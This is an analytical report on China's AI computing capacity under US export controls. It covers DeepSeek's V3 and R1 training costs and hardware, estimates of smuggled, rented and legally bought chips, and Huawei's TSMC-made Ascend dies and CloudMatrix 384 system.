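Liang Wenfeng has said that, because of the US restrictions, Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power for the same results. CSIS takes this to be the penalty for training on H800s instead of H100s. For V3, the penalty must have been smaller. The H100 has the same peak speed as the H800, so training V3 twice as fast on the same number of H100s would have required a utilization of 78% to 87%, which is implausible for a run like this, and training it four times as fast would have been impossible. Liang may have been thinking of other disadvantages, or of less carefully designed models.

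The number of chips was probably a bigger constraint. Zhao and colleagues designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but they write that DeepSeek deployed just over two thousand "due to policy and regulatory constraints". At the speed the chips achieved in training V3, that cluster would need about 10 months to match GPT-4's estimated training compute, while 16,384 chips would need about 38 days if they worked as efficiently at that scale.

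Serving users was also difficult. DeepSeek recommended at least 320 chips for the stage in which V3 writes its answers, about a sixth as many as it used for training. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the network alone would limit V3 to 67 tokens per second for each user, against a theoretical 1,200 on Nvidia's newer GB200 system, which joins 72 chips with fast links. Because the limit comes from the network, H100s connected the same way would have it too.

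When DeepSeek's app became popular in January 2025, the service had widespread outages and the company temporarily stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks a shortage of computing capacity is far more likely.

### From V3 to R1

The model behind that popularity was R1, which DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model (the version before chat training) to reason at length before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the successful ones more likely.

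For each question, mostly in mathematics, programming, science or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked them and gave each one a reward. Training then used each answer's advantage over the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

PPO, a widely used older method, relies on a second model of similar size to predict rewards. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for that model, which saves memory and computation.

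DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, in this way without any worked examples. Its score on AIME, the competition mathematics test, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The released R1, which also learned from worked examples, scored 79.8%, twice V3's result.

R1-Zero's training used little data compared with V3's. It ran for 10,400 steps, with 512 answers in each. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length, they would have totaled 211 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the tokens used to pre-train V3. Generating answers uses chips less efficiently than processing existing text, so R1-Zero's share of chip-hours would be higher than its share of tokens. Even so, most of the computing behind R1 probably went into V3.

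### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, which is the 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. The figure also leaves out salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. At about $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would cost $61 million, 11 times the stated figure.

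The $5.6 million includes $238,000 for training V3 to handle longer texts and $10,000 for chat training, so CSIS is slightly wrong to describe it as the cost of pre-training alone. The $10,000 covers about two and a half hours on the cluster, so it almost certainly excludes the cost of training the models, including an early version of R1, that generated example answers for V3 to learn from.

The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's total spending came from SemiAnalysis. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. According to CSIS, the estimate, based partly on anonymous industry sources, included 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. People often misquote the chip count as 50,000 H100s. Because the H20 is much slower than the H100, the whole collection equals about 28,000 H100s in arithmetic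 speed.

The two figures are compatible. One is the rental value of 2,048 chips for 57 days, while the other is the price of a fleet about 14 times as powerful, which a trading firm and an AI lab could use for years to run experiments, trade and serve users. DeepSeek was open about what its figure covered, but many people took it for the cost of building a model like V3 from scratch.

It is also a poor basis for comparison with the $80 million to $100 million that Kai-Fu Lee quoted for GPT-4. It is fairer to price both final runs the same way. GPT-4 was trained on an estimated 20,000 to 25,000 A100s for 95 days, equivalent to 14 million to 18 million H100 hours. At $2 per hour, that would cost $29 million to $36 million. V3's final run was therefore about five or six times cheaper, in line with the difference in compute.

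### Did DeepSeek use H100s?

The United States had never allowed H100s to be sold freely to China, so DeepSeek had a reason to hide any it owned, and its own statements about them are weak evidence. SemiAnalysis claims that DeepSeek owned 10,000 H100s, and CSIS mentions Chinese media reports that it trained R1 on them. DeepSeek could have obtained some, since smugglers were already bringing the chip into China in large numbers by the time V3 was released.

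For V3 itself, the evidence favors H800s. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom CSIS cites, noted that many of DeepSeek's methods make sense mainly for chips with slow links. Sparse experts and 8-bit arithmetic are weaker evidence because they are useful on any modern chip. Avoiding tensor parallelism is stronger evidence, because Zhao and colleagues did so specifically because of the reduced NVLink speed. The expert routing was designed for NVLink 3.2 times as fast as the network card, which also fits the H800. On an H100, NVLink would be about nine times as fast, and DeepSeek would have had good reason to pack more of a token's experts into each server.

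A company could design a model for H800s and then train it on H100s, but it would gain little, because V3's design already hid most of the communication between chips. DeepSeek also had no need to break the law to get 2,048 suitable chips, which is under 2% of the H800s that Chinese companies are thought to have bought legally.

None of this rules out that DeepSeek also had H100s. It could have used them for early experiments, for serving users or for R1, whose training method gives fewer clues about the hardware. DeepSeek probably did train V3 on H800s, as it said. The claim about the 10,000 H100s is plausible but unproven.

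### What V3 may have learned from American models

DeepSeek may also have trained V3 on the outputs of American labs' models, a technique called distillation. OpenAI told the New York Times in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". OpenAI's terms of service forbid this.

CSIS considers the evidence quite strong, because DeepSeek's early models often replied "I'm ChatGPT" when users asked what they were. But a model could pick up this habit by accident, since the web contains a lot of text from ChatGPT. Guo and colleagues write that V3's base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that DeepSeek did not add such answers on purpose. The replies fit both accounts, so they are weaker evidence than CSIS suggests.

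DeepSeek's explanation covers pre-training. For the later chat training, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says the data came from DeepSeek's own models. An internal version of R1 was used for reasoning problems, and the older V2.5 was used for writing and simple questions, with people checking its answers. This does not establish what data V2.5 itself was trained on.

The same report shows how much training on a stronger model's answers can help. V2.5's score on MATH-500 rose from 74.6 to 83.2 when DeepSeek trained it on reasoning data derived from the company's own R1 model. DeepSeek trained V3 on similar data, which probably explains part of its lead over GPT-4o in mathematics.

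Distillation can't account for most of V3's efficiency. DeepSeek still had to train on 14.8 trillion tokens, and copying another model's answers doesn't speed up the links between chips. V3's base model also scored 87.1 on MMLU before any chat training, so its general knowledge was already strong. Outputs from American models may still have improved the training data, whether DeepSeek collected them deliberately or found them on the web. OpenAI had no comparable model to learn from when it built GPT-4, so better data could explain some of the sixfold difference in compute, but there isn't enough published evidence to estimate how much.

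## After October 2023: H20s, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad

By the time DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, selling an H800 to China without a US license had been illegal for more than a year. Chinese companies could still buy the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the October 2023 limits, buy smuggled chips, or rent chips in other countries. Renting is the hardest of these to measure, and it may have given them the most computing power.

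### The H20: slow arithmetic, fast memory

The 2023 rule limited arithmetic speed but not memory. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it has more memory (96 gigabytes against the usual 80) and, by the commonly quoted specifications, reads it faster (about 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35).

This makes the H20 much better at running models than at training them. When a model writes an answer, the chip reads each parameter from memory and does about two operations with it, or one operation per byte if each parameter takes two bytes. The H20 can do 37 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, and the H100 can do about 295, so with a single user both chips spend most of their time waiting for memory. A chip serving several users at once can use each parameter several times per read. The H20 is faster than the H100 up to about 44 simultaneous users, and beyond that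 its slower arithmetic makes it the slower chip. Long texts favor the H20 again, because the chip also has to read each user's stored attention data, which it can't share between users. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for this kind of work.

Training processes thousands of tokens at once, so arithmetic speed matters far more. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 in 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours. The same run on equally efficient H20s would have taken about 17.8 million GPU-hours, or 74 days on 10,000 chips.

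ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers acquired 1,495,352 H20s, equal to 223,658 H100s in arithmetic speed. That is slightly more than the combined speed of all the A100s, A800s and H800s they bought lawfully. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the cost of the H20s at almost $18 billion, or about $12,000 per chip. Buyers therefore needed about $80,000 worth of H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one $30,000 H800.

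### Tencent's Hunyuan-Large

Tencent used H20s to train Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that it released in November 2024 along with its training code. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examined the model. On several standard tests, including MMLU, Hunyuan-Large matched or beat other openly released models, among them Meta's Llama 3.1, whose largest version was in the GPT-4 class.

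Tencent's documentation names the H20 as the training chip. Gupta and colleagues checked how far the code alone could confirm this. The training script uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips and a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation. The script also lets chips read each other's memory directly, a feature that Nvidia limits to its data-center products. These features are consistent with the H20, but also with the A100 and H100, so the only evidence for the H20 specifically is Tencent's statement. That statement is believable, since Tencent also had a large lawful stock of H800s and no obvious reason to name the wrong chip.

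Gupta and colleagues attribute Tencent's success to software that gets more out of weak hardware. Most of the techniques they list are ordinary practice on any Nvidia chip, such as 16-bit arithmetic and DeepSpeed, a Microsoft library that divides a model's parameters among many chips. The H20's large memory did help, because Tencent didn't have to break its batches of training data into smaller pieces. The sparse design also reduced the arithmetic needed, as it did for V3.

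The paper also describes the H20 as having three-quarters of the H100's performance. This cannot be true of its arithmetic speed, because the chip would then have a TPP of about 11,900 and the 2023 rule would have banned it. The correct figure is 15%, so Tencent would have needed nearly seven times as many H20s as H100s to finish in the same time. The rule therefore made training much more expensive but did not prevent it, which is a weaker conclusion than the "futility" in the paper's subtitle.

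### From the H20 ban to H200s waiting in Hong Kong

The US Commerce Department began requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. China then restricted imports of the chip, and according to Epoch AI, sales did not resume.

In December 2025 the United States approved sales of a much better chip, the H200. It has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, which puts its TPP at more than three times the 4,800 limit, and it has more memory. The United States began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. Kumar and Sahu report in *From Chips to LLMs* that Beijing responded that month by telling customs agents to block the chip. On April 22 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China because the Chinese government would not let companies buy them.

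Washington had licensed more buyers of Nvidia's H200 by July, but deliveries were still negligible, Li reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Kumar and Sahu give a lower limit of 75,000 for each of ten approved companies.

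AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that by mid-November Nvidia had stopped sending China its licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20 and H200. It had sold China $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter that ended on October 25. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were reportedly in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in.

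The sales figure can't cover all those chips, since $2.4 billion for 600,000 would be only $4,000 each. At $30,000 each, it would pay for 80,000, which fits the reported deliveries better. Nvidia may not yet have counted the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the reported number of chips may be too high. If that number is right, the Hong Kong stock has more computing power than all the foreign AI chips that ChinaTalk estimates China had bought legally by early 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the main remaining obstacle is probably Beijing's approval.

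### How many chips smugglers brought in

Selling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, so some of the trade is visible to journalists. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, used their reports to estimate the number of sellers, then multiplied it by how many chips each might sell in a year. It estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

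For 2025, ChinaTalk estimated 312,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 176,000 to 565,000. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity and records the results. Adding CNAS's figure of 140,000 chips for 2024 gave a total of 452,000. ChinaTalk counted each of those 140,000 chips as a full H100, but some were A100s, so Epoch AI converts the CNAS estimate to about 103,000 H100-equivalents.

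The largest known case involves servers from the American company Supermicro. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice charged one of its founders and two associates with conspiring to divert to China Nvidia-powered servers worth about $2.5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that these servers held chips equal to about 141,000 H100s, half the total in all the cases it collected. Prosecutors state in the indictment that servers worth $510 million reached China, and Epoch AI reads other passages as suggesting that at least half of all the chips did. The charges are not yet proven. In response to the news, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000.

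Epoch AI made its own estimate in two ways, from evidence of chips leaving legitimate suppliers and from evidence of resale in China. The first gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the second about 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first method depends heavily on what share of smuggling becomes public. Epoch AI's median guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. The cases it collected add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Without correcting for false or exaggerated allegations, the true total would be about 350,000 if 80% of smuggling becomes public and 2.8 million if 10% does.

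The estimates broadly agree, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's number, and Epoch AI adapted CNAS's method for its resale estimate. The estimates support the conclusion that smugglers brought in hundreds of thousands of chips, but not a much more precise figure.

It is less clear what Chinese labs did with the smuggled chips. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them. Gupta and colleagues found a 2024 paper, apparently from a Tencent project, whose researchers used eight H100s, but eight chips fill only one server, which the researchers could have rented.

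### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting time on chips abroad. US export controls applied to shipping or transferring a chip, and a company that rents time on a chip in Malaysia never takes possession of it. The October 2023 rule prevented companies headquartered in China from buying restricted chips for their own data centers abroad, but it didn't stop them from renting chips in data centers that other companies owned. Epoch AI describes such rentals as generally permitted if the customer wasn't under sanctions and the work wasn't for a prohibited use.

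Renting also gave Chinese customers access to better chips. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) noted that they could rent as many chips as they liked, including chips from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, which Nvidia couldn't sell to them at all. The B200, a Blackwell chip, is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies could use about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents abroad, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance. King's range is far wider, from 670,000 to 9 million. Her upper figure is all the capacity that cloud companies worldwide had available to rent, minus the leading American labs' share, so it would require every other customer to be Chinese. She thinks the true number is probably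 near the lower end.

The delay in communicating with China does not seem to prevent Chinese labs from using these chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts they could do so because of it. During training, the heavy traffic is between chips in the same data center, and the lab only has to send in data and instructions. A bigger problem is that the rented chips are spread over many sites and owners. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad may also get in the way.

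The United States restricted this channel on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the new rule would bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. Anyone who exports or transfers an advanced chip now needs a license if they know it will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that share work over a network count as one.

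That threshold equals about 758 H100s. A lab could repeat V3's training on that many chips in about five months, but would need just over two years to match GPT-4's estimated training compute, assuming 40% utilization. The rule therefore seriously limits the training of new frontier models but leaves room for smaller projects.

Data centers that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes qualifying American companies. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable, so some past arrangements that companies considered lawful could be disputed.

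### Moonshot and the Kimi models

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Within days the company stopped accepting new subscribers because it was short of computing power, as Shen reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (2026).

That month Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, alleged on social media that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably for training. The GB300 is part of the Blackwell line. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios called this a breach of US export rules. The two parts of the allegation differ legally, because a Chinese company needed a license to acquire the servers but generally didn't need one to rent time on somebody else's.

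In November, Bloomberg reported on documents that showed Moonshot renting 32 servers with B300s, another Blackwell chip, inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to Stan's *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (2026). Even if they are genuine, the deal was small, at around 640 H100-equivalents (assuming the usual eight chips per server and about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip). That is less than a third of the cluster that trained V3.

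Moonshot was also looking for Nvidia chips in Europe. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, described this as a loophole in US law at the time. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* adds that the company mainly wanted chips for running its models but also asked about training clusters. Two weeks later, the new rule restricted such deals.

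The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with Moonshot, who say the company usually puts out a major release every six months and expects this to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. This suggests that Moonshot uses overseas chips for development as well as for serving users. The effect could be indirect, though, because serving all its users from chips in China would leave fewer of those chips for research.

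Zhipu, now also called Z.AI, had planned to release a model of about 3 trillion parameters in November. One of The Business Times' sources said the release was delayed partly because American labs had improved their defenses against distillation, and that the chip rule could now push it into 2027.

### Adding up the channels

ChinaTalk added its estimates for all the channels, including chips made in China, in spring 2026.

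| Channel | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales estimates from company filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | CNAS's figure for 2024, simulation for 2025 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and Epoch AI data |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation |
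| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | Sum |

The total is about an eighth of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Only the chips from the first three channels are in China. They amount to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, of which Huawei's Ascends make up 700,000.

Slightly more than half of the total comes from smuggling and renting, the two channels with the weakest evidence. ChinaTalk estimated the rented chips by taking the clusters it knew about and multiplying by a guess to cover the rest. Its estimate for Chinese chips assumes they reach their advertised speeds, which ChinaTalk isn't sure they do.

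The low and high ends of the total are close to the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. This assumes that all the estimates are too low or too high together. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the range would be about 2.2 to 4.0 million.

ChinaTalk also published a separate estimate, based on how much computing Chinese AI companies need, that came to the same 2.8 million. The match is only limited support for that figure, because the second estimate depends on an assumed usage rate. The analysis found a minimum need of about 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumed, based on conversations and other people's estimates, that China uses only 20% of its total capacity. Assuming 40% would have given 1.4 million.

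A better check comes from a Chinese government speech pointed out by a ChinaTalk reader. It put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. If officials measured this at 16-bit precision, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips in China. If they measured it at 8-bit precision, it equals only half as many H100s.

The Substrate's forecast, "Where will China get its compute in 2026?", covers only the chips that China would acquire that year, excluding rentals. Its central estimate was the equivalent of 320,000 B300s, with a range from 150,000 to 600,000. At 2.5 H100s each, that is about 800,000 H100-equivalents, which would have increased ChinaTalk's count of chips in China by more than 40%. Legally imported H200s were to supply about 60% of this, or 480,000 chips. If Nvidia's sales amounted to about 80,000 H200s,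 the mainland had received at most a sixth of the forecast number by mid-November. The chips reportedly stored in Hong Kong would more than make up the shortfall if Beijing let them in.

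## Huawei's Ascend 910C: dies from TSMC, joined in large systems

ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei's Ascend chips provide more computing power in China than either legally bought foreign chips or smuggled ones. Huawei designs the chips, but TSMC in Taiwan made many of their dies, even though US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020.

### How an Ascend chip works

Each core of an Ascend chip has three main kinds of hardware, according to *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A matrix unit, which Huawei calls a "cube", does most of a language model's arithmetic by multiplying small blocks of numbers. Two vector units do the rest, such as adding up a row of numbers. A memory transfer engine moves data between the chip's main memory and the small buffers beside these units. Programmers have to plan more of this movement themselves than on an Nvidia chip.

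The matrix unit is much faster than the vector units, so the chip's headline speed only applies to work that suits the matrix unit. *AscendFHE* (2026), a paper about computing on encrypted data, compares one version of the 910B with the slower, plug-in version of the H100. The 910B is 2.6 times slower at multiplying matrices but 5.6 times slower at adding integers. Another drawback, described in *AMLA* (2025), is that the matrix and vector units have separate memories. Attention needs both kinds of unit, so intermediate results have to travel between them through memory shared by the whole chip.

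The 910B has one compute die. The 910C, from 2024, puts two in one package with eight stacks of memory.

| | A100 | Ascend 910B | H100 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak (teraFLOP/s) | 312 | 295–400 | 989 | 758 |
| H100-equivalents | 0.32 | 0.30–0.40 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 64 | 80 | 128 |
| Memory speed (TB/s) | 2.0 | 1.6–1.8 | 3.35 | 3.2 |
| Links to other chips (GB/s, both directions) | 600 | about 392 | 900 | about 700 |

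The Nvidia speeds match those in *SGEMM-cube* (2025), but the Ascend figures are less certain. Huawei has never published specifications for the 910B, as *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) notes, and the 392 gigabytes per second is a third-party estimate. *MindVL* (2025) lists no dedicated link for the 910B, which is probably wrong, since Xue and colleagues describe one. The range in arithmetic speed reflects real differences between the versions of the chip that Huawei sells. *MindVL* gives 400 teraFLOP/s for the 910B1 and 376 for the 910B2, while *AscendFHE* gives 295 for the 910B3.

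The table's figure for the 910C is 758 teraFLOP/s, double the 379 that Xue and colleagues report for one die. Huawei's figure for a 384-chip system works out to 781 teraFLOP/s per chip, so the error is probably small. The link speed is based on the assumption that each chip has seven optical connections, each running at 400 gigabits per second.

The 910B is roughly an A100 with less memory. The 910C has about three-quarters of the H100's arithmetic speed, almost the same memory speed and 60% more memory, but it uses much more silicon. Epoch AI puts each of its two dies at about 665 square millimeters, so together they have 1.6 times the area of the H100's single die. The 910C therefore does less than half as much arithmetic per square millimeter as the H100.

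### How Huawei got 2.9 million dies from TSMC

TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei on September 15, 2020, after the United States tightened its export rules. Huawei got around this by having another Chinese company, Sophgo, place the orders. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometer wafers this way. It puts the total at 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs.

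The two estimates are at least consistent with each other. At about $10,000 per wafer, a commonly quoted price for this process, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers. Each wafer would then have to yield 58 working dies, out of the roughly 80 of this size that fit on it.

The scheme came to light in the fall of 2024, when the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a 910B and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, as Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) reports. That October, TSMC also told US and Taiwanese authorities that a customer's chip "might have been diverted to a restricted entity", according to its annual report, quoted in the newsletter TechSoda.

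Sophgo, which has ties to the cryptocurrency mining equipment maker Bitmain, said it had no direct business links with Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. But *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) reports that people familiar with the US investigation told Reuters the chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B.

A year later TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C too, along with older high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). A handful of teardowns can't establish what share of all Ascends contain TSMC dies. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues thought the vast majority did, and said that every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others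 had obtained contained them.

The US Commerce Department's investigation could cost TSMC $1 billion or more, according to Reuters's sources. Patel and colleagues write that TSMC already faces this fine, but Reuters reported it only as a possibility. For comparison, the hard-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for selling Huawei more than $1.1 billion worth of drives.

In its defense, TSMC says that its role as a foundry "inherently limits its visibility" into how customers use its chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability* (2025). This is a fair point about the end user, but TSMC could see that it was making a very large die for Sophgo, and AI chips need large dies made on an advanced process.

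The US rule that followed in January 2025 relies on what a foundry can check. The foundry must presume that a chip made at 16 nanometers or below is a restricted AI chip unless there are specific grounds to think otherwise. For example, an approved company may have designed the chip, or an approved packaging company may have confirmed that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

Enforcement seems to have been patchy. In August 2026 a member of the House of Representatives was still calling on the government to enforce the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the requirements that November, so that foundries can no longer judge a chip's performance by their customer's specifications. TSMC reportedly responded by pausing shipments to Chinese chip designers (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses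 shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*).

### A stockpile in the form of dies

Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and was on course to ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). These figures are weaker evidence than they seem for the common view that the 910C proves China can make its own advanced AI chips.

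Each 910B contains one die and each 910C contains two, so those two years of shipments required between 2.0 million and 2.2 million working dies. The 2.9 million dies from TSMC would have covered that, leaving at least 700,000 for packaging failures and later production. SMIC was also making Ascend dies by then, and some of the shipped chips contained them. But Huawei could have shipped the same number without SMIC, so the growth in shipments alone is weak evidence of what China can manufacture.

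In effect, the dies were another stockpile, like High-Flyer's A100s or Tencent's H800s, and probably a more valuable one. If made into chips in the proportions that Patel, Nishball and Xie give, they would amount to 1.0 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all the foreign AI chips that China had bought legally. The $500 million doesn't include memory or packaging, but it was still very little to pay for that much computing power.

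Unlike a finished chip, each stockpiled die is useless until Huawei has memory to put next to it. Huawei had also stockpiled foreign memory.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its foreign stock during 2026. SemiAnalysis couldn't verify rumors from 2025 that another intermediary was still supplying Huawei with TSMC wafers.

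### CloudMatrix 384: making up for weaker chips with more of them

Nvidia's chips kept improving while Huawei was using up these dies. A 910C has less than a third of the 16-bit speed of a chip in the GB200 NVL72, a rack that joins 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Huawei responded by joining 384 of its own chips in one system, the CloudMatrix 384.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
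| AI chips | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| 16-bit peak (petaFLOP/s) | 300 | 180 |
| Memory (TB) | 49 | about 14 |
| Memory speed (TB/s) | 1,229 | about 580 |
| Power (kW) | about 560 | about 140 |

The power figure for CloudMatrix comes from Heise's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*. The Nvidia figure follows from SemiAnalysis's estimate that Huawei's system uses 4.1 times as much power.

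Huawei's lead in arithmetic speed depends on the numerical precision. The 910C supports 16-bit and 8-bit numbers but not Blackwell's 4-bit format. At 4 bits, the Nvidia rack reaches 720 petaFLOP/s, or the 1,440 that Heise cites if it skips zeros. CloudMatrix reaches about 600 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits, well ahead of the Nvidia rack's 360 at that precision but somewhat behind its comparable 4-bit speed.

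The engineering achievement is mostly in the network. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 48 servers, each with eight 910Cs, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips. Another 112 switch chips in four separate racks connect the servers. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within one, and data takes less than a microsecond longer to arrive. On DeepSeek's H800 cluster, links between servers had only a quarter of the usable speed of links inside them.

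Nvidia can use copper cables because its 72 chips sit close together in one rack. Huawei uses optical links because its chips are spread over 16 racks, which is too far for copper at these speeds. Its system has 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. Nvidia designed a 256-chip system with optical links in 2022 but never put it into production, because the optics made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

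Huawei accepted that CloudMatrix would use 2.5 times as much energy per operation as Nvidia's rack. Patel and colleagues argue that this matters little in China, where electricity is plentiful and advanced chips are scarce. They seem right about electricity, but the design doesn't ease the chip shortage, because it uses 768 large compute dies where Nvidia's uses 144.

Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, tested the system on DeepSeek-R1, using 256 of the 384 chips. The table shows tokens per second for each chip. The H800 figures come from DeepSeek and the H100 figures from SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

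| Task | 910C | H800, in DeepSeek's service | H800, DeepSeek's test | H100, SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | 5,655 | 4,026 | 7,839 | 6,288 |
| Writing answers | 1,943 | 1,850 | 2,325 | 2,172 |

The 910C was about 10% slower than the H100 at both tasks, which is a good result for a chip with 23% less arithmetic speed. The paper's abstract instead gives 6,688 tokens per second for reading prompts, a projection that assumes the work is perfectly balanced across the chips.

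Zuo and colleagues also emphasize that the 910C produced more tokens per unit of arithmetic speed than the Nvidia chips did. This comparison isn't very meaningful for writing answers, which depends mainly on memory speed. The 910C nearly matches the H100's memory speed, so its weaker arithmetic automatically improves the ratio.

The communication results are more impressive. With a model's experts spread over 256 participants, sending tokens to them took 152 microseconds on CloudMatrix and 194 on H800s, while combining their outputs took 149 microseconds on CloudMatrix and 360 on H800s. When DeepSeek trained V3, it had to set aside part of each H800 to handle this traffic.

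### What changes at 8,192 chips

In September 2025 Huawei announced a much larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, planned for the end of 2026. It joins 8,192 Ascend 950DTs, chips from the generation after the 910C. Based on Epoch AI's figures for that chip, the system would have the arithmetic speed of about 4,100 H100s, nearly 14 times that of a CloudMatrix 384, and 1.2 petabytes of memory.

The main change with the Atlas 950 is that an entire large training run could fit inside one fast network. Half of one Atlas 950 would match the arithmetic speed of the H800 cluster that trained V3. Matching it with CloudMatrix would take seven systems, which would have to exchange data over a slower network. Developers could divide a model more freely, because they wouldn't need to keep the heaviest traffic within a group of 8 or 384 chips.

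Huawei can't expand the CloudMatrix design just by adding servers. Each of its second-level switch chips has 48 ports, one for each server, so the network is full at 48 servers, or 384 AI chips. A larger system needs switches with more ports, another level of switches, or a different layout.

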